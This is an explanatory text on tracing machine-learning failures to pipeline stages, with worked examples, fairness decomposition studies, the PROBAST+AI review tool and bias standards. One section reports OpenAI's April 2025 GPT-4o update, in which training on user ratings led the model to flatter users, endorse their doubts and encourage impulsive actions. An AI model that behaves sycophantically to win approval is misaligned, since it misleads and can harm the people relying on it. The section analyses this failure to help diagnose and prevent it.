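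The results of a randomised trial in Swedish clinics may also not hold elsewhere. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the AI would be compared with a different standard of care. Other hospitals have different machines and patients, and the software upgrade that tripled one system's recalls shows how much equipment alone can matter. A hospital can first run the AI on its own recent mammograms without showing anyone the results, then compare them with later diagnoses. This would reveal a badly set threshold, but not how the hospital's radiologists would respond to the AI's advice. To learn that, the hospital would have to let some of them use the AI, preferably in a small randomised trial of its own.

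## Tracing an error to its stage and choosing a repair

When a test or trial shows that a model is failing, the team has to find out why, because the same symptom can call for different repairs. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. The other builds a model that rates job applicants from their résumés, and it rarely recommends women. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model still rarely recommends them.

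The heart-attack model was trained on data from too few women. The hiring model was trained on people's ratings of earlier applicants, and those ratings were unfair to women. Every new résumé came with the same kind of rating, so the extra data repeated the error.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag describe the pipeline as a series of functions. A sampling function *s* picks the development sample from the target population. The function *r* turns the characteristics a team would like to know into recorded features, and *t* turns the outcome it would like to know into a recorded label. Training produces *f*, which predicts the recorded label from the recorded features, and *k* scores those predictions on test data. Finally, *h* combines a prediction with outside information *z*, such as a doctor's own impression, to produce a decision. For a new person with characteristics *x*,

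decision = *h*(*f*(*r*(*x*)), *z*)

The functions *s* and *t* don't appear in this formula, but they determine the examples from which training produces *f*.

Suresh and Guttag name seven sources of harm and link most of them to one or two of these functions. They call each source a bias, meaning a cause of harm and not only a statistical error. They give no checklist of repairs because they don't want to imply that a complete set exists, so the last column has only examples.

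| Source | Where it arises | What goes wrong | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world itself | Accurate data lead to a harmful result | Sample some cases more heavily than they occur |
| Representation bias | Target population or *s* | The sample has too few of the people the model will serve | Collect more data on them |
| Measurement bias | *r* or *t* | A recorded feature or label is a poor proxy | Measure or label differently |
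| Aggregation bias | *f* | One rule covers groups that need different rules | Let the rule vary between groups |
| Learning bias | *f* | The training objective sacrifices some cases | Change the objective |
| Evaluation bias | *k* or the test data | The test doesn't represent real use | Add test cases, or report results by group |
| Deployment bias | *h* | People use the output in a way the builders didn't plan for | Change how people see and use the output |

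Collecting more data changes only *s*. This was enough for the heart-attack model because its features and labels were sound. In the hiring model the fault was in *t*, and every added résumé passed through the same *t*. Conversely, if a sample contains hardly any women, better labels won't supply the missing cases.

More data can also fail to fix an error when both the sample and the labels are good. If a symptom raises the risk of a disease in women and lowers it in men, a model that gives the symptom a single weight will be wrong for at least one sex, however many patients it learns from. This is called aggregation bias, and the repair is to let the model treat the symptom differently for each sex.

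### From a symptom to a cause

The framework lists places to look but doesn't set an order for the search. A sensible one is:

1. Describe the symptom in numbers, including which cases it affects, and check that chance is an unlikely explanation.
2. Check the reference answers, because every later measurement depends on them.
3. List the causes that could produce the symptom, and work out what each would predict that the others wouldn't.
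4. Run the cheapest test that separates them, changing one thing at a time.
5. Make the repair and test it on new cases, including kinds that the model handled well before.

Simple tests could have told the two colleagues' problems apart before either collected more data. The first could have retrained her model on half the women's records. If it then missed many more heart attacks in women, more records would probably help. The second could have removed names and other signs of sex from some old résumés and asked several people to rate them again. If the women's ratings rose, he would have known the error was in the labels.

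If the model is already harming people, the team should withdraw it or go back to an earlier version before starting this search.

### Two hospitals

In this made-up example, a model that reads scans finds 90 of 100 recorded cases of a disease at hospital A, where it was developed, but only 70 of 100 at hospital B. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

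The team checks the labels first. Experts who can't see the model's answers review all 200 recorded cases. They conclude that 12 of the 30 patients the model missed at B never had the disease, and they confirm every other label. So the model found 70 of 88 real cases at B, or about 80 per cent.

Next, the team retrains the model with more scans from B, using patients not in the test. The new model finds 75 of the 88 cases, or 85 per cent. The team then sorts the cases by machine. The model found 54 of the 60 scanned on newer machines (90 per cent, as at A) but only 21 of the 28 scanned on one old machine. When the hospital rescans those 28 patients on a newer machine, the model finds 25 of them.

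| | Cases found at B | Sensitivity | Gap from A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 70 of 100 | 70.0% | 20.0 |
| After relabelling | 70 of 88 | 79.5% | 10.5 |
| After retraining | 75 of 88 | 85.2% | 4.8 |
| After rescanning | 79 of 88 | 89.8% | 0.2 |

The experts had to check the labels at both hospitals. Suppose A's records had the same fault, and 6 of the 10 patients the model missed there were not cases either. Its sensitivity at A would then be 90/94, or 96 per cent, and the gap after relabelling would be 16 points. Checking only B's labels would then have made the gap look smaller than it was. The experts should also check a random sample of patients recorded as healthy, since doctors and the model may have missed some of the same cases.

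The later steps rely on small numbers. If the retrained model found five more cases and lost none, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 16. The difference between the machines could also be chance, or the old machine might be in a clinic whose patients are harder to diagnose. Scanning the same patients on both machines rules out a difference in patients, and it costs much less than replacing a machine that turns out to be fine.

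In the table, retraining recovers five cases and rescanning recovers four, but these numbers depend on the order of the steps. Suppose three of the five cases that retraining recovered came from the old machine, and rescanning would have recovered them too.

| | Retraining first | Rescanning first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that retraining recovers | 5 | 2 |
| Cases that rescanning recovers | 4 | 7 |
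| Total | 9 | 9 |

It would therefore be misleading to report that the old machine caused four of the nine misses. If the hospital can afford only one repair, it needs to know that retraining alone would correct five cases and rescanning alone would correct seven.

### Bias, variance and noise in a gap between groups

Collecting data from a new hospital is expensive, so it helps to predict whether more data will close a gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, do this by dividing each group's error into three parts. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features. *Bias*, in this technical sense, is the error that comes from the difference between that best rule and the model that training typically produces. *Variance* is the error that comes from the difference between this typical model and the one that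 a particular training sample happens to produce. For groups 0 and 1,

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

With squared error, the three parts add up to the total error, but when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the formula subtracts some of the variance. This is because variation between samples makes some models right where the typical model is wrong.

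Each part needs a different repair. A difference in variance usually means one group has too few examples, so the team should collect more from that group. A difference in bias means the model is too simple to fit both groups well, and a more flexible one may help. If the noise differs, the recorded features predict the outcome better in one group than in the other, so the team has to record new features. Chen and colleagues prove that without new information, the team can close such a gap only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions.

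To tell these apart, a team can plot each group's error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

where *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, while *δ* is a floor made up of noise and any remaining bias. Suppose a model has an error rate of 11 per cent in group A and 15 per cent in group B, which has only 400 examples. Two different curves could explain B's error.

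| Examples from group B | 1/√*n* + 0.10 | 0.2/√*n* + 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 400 (now) | 15% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 14.2% |

More data would close the gap on the first curve, but on the second, 9,600 more examples would reduce B's error by less than one point. The team can find out which curve is closer by retraining with 100 of its 400 examples. If the floor is high, it can try a more flexible model before paying to measure new variables.

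Chen and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 per cent of the high-earning women and 39 per cent of the high-earning men, a gap of 6 points. Their curves suggest that unlimited data of the same kind would reduce this gap to about 4 points but leave the gap in false positives roughly unchanged, at about 8 points. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women and 16 per cent of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that more detailed job categories might help there, though they didn't test this.

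The largest group doesn't always have the lowest error rate. In a second study, of deaths in intensive care, white patients made up 71 per cent of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 per cent. Black patients had a similar death rate to Hispanic patients but a very different error rate. A team should therefore compare the groups' errors before deciding where to collect more data.

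These forecasts are limited because the floor is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size, and no method can reliably separate noise from bias without assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues don't analyze faulty labels. By their definitions, a hiring model that perfectly reproduces prejudiced ratings would have no bias, variance or noise, which is another reason to check the labels first.

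### Dividing a drop in performance

A model's error can also rise when it moves to a new place or time. Some of the increase may come from a different mix of cases. The rest comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, so that people with the same recorded features now have different outcomes than before. Economists have long used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to divide disparities such as wage gaps in a similar way.

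Suppose a bank's loan model does worse this year than last year.

| | Share of applicants, last year | Error, last year | Share of applicants, this year | Error, this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 80% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 12% | 100% | 28% |

The error has risen by 16 points, but how much of the rise is attributed to the changed mix and how much to the changed relation depends on which change is applied first. With this year's applicants and last year's error rates, the error would have been 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 per cent. On this calculation, the mix accounts for 4 points and the relation for the other 12. With last year's applicants and this year's error rates, the error would have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 per cent, so the relation accounts for 4 points and the mix for 12.

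Both calculations are correct. Each change alone adds 4 points, and the other 8 arise only because both happened together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides such joint effects so that the shares add up to the total. Averaging the two orders, for example, assigns 8 points to each change. This convention is reasonable, but the bank shouldn't expect to remove exactly 8 points by repairing one cause. The method also needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which. In a test with a wrong diagram, it attributed the effect of a single change to two parts of the data.

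Some new cases have no counterpart in the old data, so nobody can say whether the relation has changed for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the relation only on shared cases, meaning kinds that are common in both datasets. To find them, they train a second model to tell old cases from new ones, and give the most weight to cases it can't place confidently. Let *R*(*x*) be the model's average error on cases with features *x*, and let E with a subscript be an average over the old, new or shared cases. Then

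increase in error = (E_shared[*R*_old] − E_old[*R*_old]) + E_shared[*R*_new − *R*_old] + (E_new[*R*_new] − E_shared[*R*_new])

The middle terms cancel, leaving the new error minus the old one. The three parts suggest different repairs:

| Part of the increase | What has changed | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| First | Familiar but difficult cases are more common | Give those cases more weight in the old training data |
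| Second | The same features now go with different outcomes | Label new data, or record a missing variable |
| Third | Cases that were rare or absent before are common | Collect and label those cases |

Cai and colleagues tested this on census data by predicting who has a job. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, most of its extra error on the general population fell in the third part. Training on people of all ages raised the model's accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When young people were instead overrepresented in the training data, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

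In another test, a model trained on data from West Virginia was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland, largely because the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed. The researchers had left out education, which differs between the states, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent. But they had created this fault themselves, so they knew which variable was missing. A team with a real fault would see only that the relation had changed, and would have to work out why.

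The split of the increase between the first and third parts also depends partly on how a shared case is defined, although Cai and colleagues found that their broad conclusions changed little with other definitions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds that many methods of this kind give no confidence intervals, which matters when a new site has few labelled cases.

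An average drop in accuracy can also hide a larger drop in a subgroup. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first test whether changed inputs, or a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, caused a large drop in any sizeable subgroup. If so, they test which variables could explain it. They tried this on a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6 per cent on average, but by 15 per cent in a subgroup containing 42 per cent of the patients.

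The tests identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relation. Changes in both can mean that a variable's definition has changed, so the researchers checked how they had received each hospital's data and found that the two hospitals' visit counts came from different extraction procedures. Retraining could have hidden this fault without removing it. After the researchers corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

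A negative result from these tests is weaker evidence than a positive one. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each site, the test for a changed relation detected a real change only 56 per cent of the time.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Several stages contributed to the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

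OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller account later that week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described problems at four stages.

| Stage | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Labels | The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers |
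| Training | The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Evaluation | The standard tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy |
| Decision to release | Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company relied on the good results from tests and users |

Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the company had added to training. If people reward flattery, then flattery raises both the training reward and the trial score, so the trial could not be an independent check on that signal.

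OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The update changed, among other things, how feedback was used, the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Suppose each of these three changes adds 2 points of pressure towards flattery, and the behaviour becomes obvious above 5. Any two changes add only 4 points, but all three add 6. Removing any one of them would fix the problem, so each could look like the sole cause.

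The account doesn't report experiments that would settle this. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the changes "may have played a part". Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, which is expensive, though smaller models might give some guidance.

OpenAI could roll back the update without a full diagnosis, but it needs one to prevent another such failure. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. These repairs to evaluation and decision-making should help catch a similar fault, but they don't change the feedback signal. In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised to revise how it collects feedback and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to the probable source.

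### Fairness constraints and tax audits

A repair at the wrong stage can do more harm than good. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service could use machine learning to choose which taxpayers to audit. The data came from about 71,900 audits of randomly selected people, which avoided the selective labels problem. Each model chose 0.644 per cent of taxpayers.

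One model predicted whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200. About 96.5 per cent of the people it selected had done so, but almost all of them had lower-middle or middle incomes, and none were in the top fifth. Yet understatement was more common among people with higher incomes, and the largest average amounts were in the top tenth. To correct this, the researchers tried adding fairness constraints between income groups during training, and also tried predicting how much tax each person had failed to report.

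| What the model predicted | Fairness constraint | Revenue from audits | Audits that found no significant understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone understated their tax | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Whether someone understated their tax | Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Whether someone understated their tax | Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Whether someone understated their tax | Equal error rates | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
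| How much they understated it by | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The main fault was the choice of what to predict. Ranking people by their chance of owing more tax puts someone with a 95 per cent chance of owing an extra $500 above someone with a 40 per cent chance of owing an extra $50,000, although auditing the second person would raise about 42 times as much on average. Predicting the amount corrected this and moved many audits to people with high incomes. The constraints left the wrong target in place. They also failed to produce the intended equality, because they applied to the model's predictions for everyone, while the audits covered only the people with the highest scores.

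Changing the target also had drawbacks. Nearly a quarter of the audits now fell on people who had not significantly understated their tax, and the total cost rose from about $80 million to $500 million. A later step could also undo the benefit. When the researchers selected audits by the return on each dollar spent, nearly all of them fell on people with lower incomes, even with the better target, because the agency can audit those people cheaply by post.

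### Does stage-by-stage diagnosis work?

The tax and health-spending studies described earlier are good evidence that a repair at the right stage can achieve much more than one at the wrong stage. They are weaker evidence that a framework helps ordinary teams find that stage, because specialists with unusually good data conducted both studies, and published cases probably overrepresent successful diagnoses.

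Singh and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a model in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then used it in Louisiana, where its AUC was 69.2 out of 100. Retraining it for everyone with all the variables raised the AUC to 73.0. Updating it only for the subgroup and the demographic variables that their tests had identified raised it to 74.8. Retraining for everyone also made predictions worse in one small subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8, compared with 66.4 for the targeted update. But the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and the results come from one dataset. They support a particular statistical tool more than the general practice of classifying errors by stage.

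People can find the classification hard to apply. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gave 37 students a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm, then half an hour to diagnose a system of their choice. All had taken at least one machine learning course, but they struggled to link a harm to a plausible cause, or a cause to a suitable remedy. One group thought that a child-welfare tool was harsher on Black families because it recorded race in only three categories, though having few categories wouldn't produce that result. Others blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lecture helped, but it suggests that a short introduction isn't enough.

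The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. They describe researchers who hired people from a Chicago community to interpret local teenagers' tweets, because general-purpose language tools could mistake song lyrics for threats. They use this work to illustrate aggregation bias, since one model doesn't suit every group, and later cite it as a repair for measurement bias, since it produced better labels. In the two-hospital example, the old scanner could count as a measurement problem, or as a representation problem because the model had learned from too few of its images. A team that tests both repairs doesn't need to decide which category is right.

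A more serious difficulty is that stages interact, so a repair at one stage can worsen the effect of an error at another. Black and colleagues cite research in which collecting extra data to correct an unrepresentative sample made a model more unfair when the labels were also biased. This can happen because a model with few examples of a group mostly applies patterns learned from other groups, while a model with many examples can learn the errors in that group's labels. Collecting the extra data would still be worthwhile, but only after the labels were corrected.

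Tools for finding the faulty stage were also scarce. Black and colleagues searched the fairness research published up to 2022 and found about 300 papers on particular stages of the pipeline. Only 17 per cent offered a way to measure whether a choice at some stage would lead to unfairness, while many more proposed remedies. They also found no evaluation of whether datasheets, a well-known way of documenting a dataset, prevent mistakes when teams build real systems.

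Without such tools, a search can take too long to be useful. After a civil rights group raised concerns about the lending company Upstart, outside investigators looked for a less discriminatory version of its model by trying different combinations of features. They found one that was somewhat less accurate, but Upstart had already updated its model by the time they finished. Black and colleagues think that examining the whole pipeline might have produced a better model sooner, though nobody tried it in that case. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in several models, giving the models to teams with and without a framework, and comparing how quickly each team found the fault and how well its repair worked on new data.

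## Reviewing a finished system stage by stage

Most people who have to judge a model can't run diagnostic experiments on it. A hospital considering a purchase, or an editor considering a paper, usually sees a published study, a manual and perhaps a description of the data. They can still follow the pipeline in order and check whether the documents rule out the usual errors at each step.

Medicine has the best-developed tool for this kind of review. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 34 questions to ask about any model that predicts a person's health. It replaces the 2019 version, PROBAST.

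### How PROBAST+AI works

The reviewer first writes down the intended use, including which patients the model is for, what it should predict and when. The questions that follow fall into four domains, which roughly match steps of the pipeline.

| Domain | Pipeline step | Questions on development | Questions on evaluation | One of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Collecting data | 3 | 3 | Whether exclusions left a representative dataset |
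| Predictors | Preparing the inputs | 4 | 4 | Whether each input was available when the model would be used |
| Outcome | Labelling | 4 | 4 | Whether staff judged the outcome without knowing the inputs |
| Analysis | Training and testing | 5 | 7 | Whether the team avoided leakage |

The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and, for some questions, not applicable. The reviewer weighs the answers and rates each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A "no" is a warning but doesn't automatically make the domain high risk. For the first three domains, the reviewer also rates applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, inputs and outcome match the intended use.

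The reviewer judges development and evaluation separately, rating concern about quality for the first and risk of bias for the second. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once but researchers can test many times. In this tool, bias means systematic error in the estimate of the model's performance, so a study that correctly reports that a model misses half of all cases can have a low risk of bias.

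### An invented study of delirium

Suppose a company sells a program that predicts, on admission, which patients with a broken hip will become delirious (suddenly and severely confused) after surgery. According to its study, 84 per cent of the patients it flagged became delirious. A reviewer might answer five of the evaluation questions like this:

| Question | What the study reports | Answer |
|---|---|---|
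| Is the dataset representative? | The team left out patients who couldn't complete a memory test on admission | No |
| Were the inputs available at the time of prediction? | One input is the total dose of sedatives during the stay | No |
| Did staff judge the outcome without knowing the inputs? | Nurses recorded delirium after reading each patient's file | Probably no |
| Did the team avoid leakage? | The team split the data at random, but doesn't say whether it chose the inputs before or after | No information |
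| Did the team test on the natural mix of cases? | The test set has 500 patients with delirium and 500 without | No |

The excluded patients were probably among those at greatest risk. The sedative dose is a worse problem. Doctors sometimes give sedatives to calm delirious patients, so this input partly records the outcome.

The artificial mix of cases explains the 84 per cent. If the program flags 80 per cent of patients who become delirious and 15 per cent of those who don't, it flags 400 of the 500 delirious patients in the test set and 75 of the 500 others, so 84 per cent of its flags are right. If only 10 per cent of ordinary patients become delirious, the same program flags 80 correctly and 135 wrongly in every 1,000, so 37 per cent of its flags are right.

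The reviewer would give both the development and this evaluation a poor rating. Now suppose a second hospital tests the finished program on 3,000 consecutive patients. It enters only what staff knew on admission, and assessors who can't see those inputs check for delirium. It finds an AUC of 0.66. The development is still poor, but the new evaluation has a low risk of bias, so the reviewer can believe the disappointing result.

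Moons and colleagues warn against confusing bias with imprecision, the random error that comes from a small test. Yet one of their evaluation questions is about sample size, so a "high risk of bias" rating can partly reflect random error.

### Most studies fail

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied the original PROBAST to 152 medical machine learning studies from 2018 and 2019. They rated 148 of their 171 assessments (87 per cent) at high risk of bias; 19 of the 171 were assessments of tests on outside data. Most of the problems were in the analysis domain, where they rated 84 per cent of the newly developed models at high risk, compared with 9 per cent in the predictors domain. More than half of the models had fewer than ten patients with the outcome for each input the developers considered.

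| Question about the 152 developed models | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable data source | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Inputs available at the time of use | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| Outcome judged without knowing the inputs | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Missing data handled properly | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Suitable measures of performance | 10% | 30% | 60% |

More recent reviews are no more encouraging. In *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) used PROBAST+AI to assess 90 studies of models that predict preterm birth, stillbirth and low birth weight for gestational age. They rated every evaluation at high risk of bias, and they rated the development of all but two models as poor and the other two as unclear. Some models used the baby's birth weight or the method of delivery, which are known too late to help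 prevent these outcomes. Studies published since 2022 were no better than earlier ones.

Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies and rated model development at high risk in 156 and evaluation at high risk in 164. None had a low overall risk. In 122 studies, the model only identified kidney disease that patients already had, although many such papers call this "prediction". A clinic that wants to prevent the disease would need a different model, even if this kind scored well.

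*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* reached a more favorable result with the original PROBAST, rating 14 of 26 studies at low risk of bias. Excluding the other 12 lowered the median AUC only from 0.820 to 0.800. A high-risk rating therefore doesn't mean that a score is badly wrong, although the remaining studies may have shared some undetected faults.

The ratings seem to predict how much a model's performance drops on new patients. Researchers who rated 556 published clinical models found that the median loss of discrimination was 11.7 per cent for high-risk models and 0.9 per cent for low-risk ones. But only 20 of the 556 were low-risk, so the second figure is based on few models.

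### How well reviewers agree

*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) collected PROBAST ratings from 139 reviews. Agreement between raters was low, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.04 to 0.26 for whole domains and −0.14 to 0.49 for single questions. By contrast, when 27 pairs of experts assessed 760 COVID-19 models, the adjusted kappa for the overall rating was 0.82 for development and 0.78 for validation. The experts agreed less on domains and single questions.

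The choice of formula may explain part of this difference. Suppose two reviewers each rate 95 of 100 studies as high risk and 5 as low. They agree on 91 of the high ratings and 1 of the low ones, or 92 per cent of the total. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16

The adjusted version, computed from the same ratings, assumes that each rating is equally likely by chance, which gives (0.92 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.84. Each reviewer approved five studies, but they had only one approval in common. One reviewer's "low risk" rating therefore gives a buyer little reassurance, even when overall agreement looks excellent.

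Training and agreed rules probably help. The COVID-19 reviewers decided in advance how to answer some of the questions and discussed their differences afterwards. These discussions changed answers to individual questions but never an overall rating.

Some reviewers now get help from language models. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* describes a review in which ChatGPT helped produce preliminary PROBAST+AI judgements, which two people then checked. This saves time, but people tend to follow suggestions they have seen. If both reviewers see the same draft judgement, their agreement is weaker evidence that the judgement is right.

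### What data owners should record

Reviewers can answer questions about the data only if someone wrote the facts down. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet*. In it, the dataset's owner explains why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it.

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to health data in the STANDING Together recommendations, published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. They recommend that dataset owners describe who is in the data and what its limitations are, including which groups are missing or poorly represented, and that developers investigate how those limitations could affect different groups of patients. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop the recommendations, according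 to *Data Fit for Health Equity*.

Good figures on how often data owners follow either scheme are hard to find. Xinyu Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most popular datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, usually had complete descriptions, while datasets that nobody had downloaded rarely did. In medicine, Andaur Navarro and colleagues couldn't tell, for 31 per cent of the developed models and 12 of the 19 outside tests, whether the patients were chosen appropriately.

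Even a thorough description can omit something its writer never noticed. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) used interviews and the limited documentation they could get to look for faults in the data of a Spanish project on diseases of ageing. In a study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. When the team added one, 35 per cent of the women and none of the men belonged in it. A datasheet that said "occupation, standard categories" would have been accurate, and few reviewers would have questioned it.

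### Official definitions and duties

Researchers disagree about what "bias" means, and so do official texts. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report from two international standards bodies, defines it as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that a classifier needs some bias in this sense, because its job is to treat different cases differently. The definition would count a perfect disease test as biased but not a scale that adds 2 kg to everyone's weight, because the scale treats everyone the same. The ISO report discusses unjust outcomes separately, under fairness.

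The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts bias into three kinds in Special Publication 1270 (2022). *Systemic* bias comes from institutions whose normal practices put some groups at a disadvantage. *Statistical and computational* bias includes errors from unrepresentative samples, and would also include the faulty scale. *Human* bias comes from the way people think, such as when they trust a program too much.

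The European Union's AI Act does not define bias or fairness, as Barr and colleagues note. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must take suitable measures against these biases. They must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which should expose some poor proxies.

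| Text | Stages it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI | Data collection to evaluation | How people use the model, and feedback loops |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Human assumptions, data and engineering decisions | In Barr and colleagues' account, the path from use back to new data |
| NIST SP 1270 | The whole life of a system, including use | Binding requirements |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Design choices, collection, labelling and preparation of training and test data | The training algorithm and users' behaviour |

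Other articles of the AI Act fill some of the gaps in Article 10, with rules on accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Like Article 10, academic schemes often leave out later stages. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine schemes and found that five included the choice of problem and only two included monitoring after release.

The ISO and NIST texts are guidance and create no legal duties by themselves. The AI Act is binding, but its timetable has been in doubt. The version adopted in 2024 applied Article 10 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A reviewer should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text.

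The Act also affects which documents a reviewer can read. Barr and colleagues note that both the technical documentation and the instructions for use must cover a system's performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. The technical documentation is mainly for the authorities, so a hospital may have only the instructions.

### Paperwork and undisclosed data

One objection to these tools is that when two teams do identical work, the one that describes it more fully will get the better rating. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept to the original PROBAST partly for this reason. The review team expected that PROBAST+AI ratings of older studies would mostly reflect missing details rather than demonstrated bias.

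Missing details don't explain most of the bad ratings in Andaur Navarro and colleagues' review, because their rules rated a domain "unclear" when information was missing and "high" only when at least one answer was "no" or "probably no". When a seller has left something out, the reviewer can ask for it, and a refusal is useful information. Alderman and colleagues say they intend their recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist.

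A single overall rating can also hide the reason for it. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* rates any study without an outside test as high risk for that reason alone, so it also reports the risk of bias without that question and, separately, how many studies had an outside test. Moons and colleagues, however, allow an overall rating of low risk without an outside test if the dataset was large, the team tested the model properly within it, and the other domains raised no concern. Buyers should read the answers to individual questions, which show whether a system needs a new test because it lacks an outside one, or a new model because an input arrives too late.

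A harder objection to answer is that reviewers can't see undisclosed data. If a team dropped its most difficult patients, even a well-written paper may contain no trace of it. Published data may not be enough either, since two critiques of the civil war study missed the leak. Better questions can't solve this, so someone independent has to examine the records and code, or test the model on cases that the developers never had.

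### What documents alone can establish

A reviewer can sometimes reject a claim from the documents alone. If the list of inputs includes something that staff record only after the outcome, the published score doesn't apply to real use, however many patients were in the study. The documents can also show that a study tested the wrong kind of patient or predicted the wrong thing for the buyer's purpose.

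The answers are much weaker evidence that a system works. Even if every answer is satisfactory, the labels may contain a mistake that all the annotators shared, because the questions cover how people assigned the labels, not whether each label is correct. A reviewer also usually can't tell from the documents how large an error is or in which direction it goes. In the delirium study, the sedative input probably raised the score, but leaving out the most confused patients could have raised or lowered it.

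Documents written before a sale also can't show how a particular hospital's staff will respond to the alerts, or whether its patients resemble those in the study. Moons and colleagues write that the ultimate assessment of a model's fairness comes when people use it in daily care.
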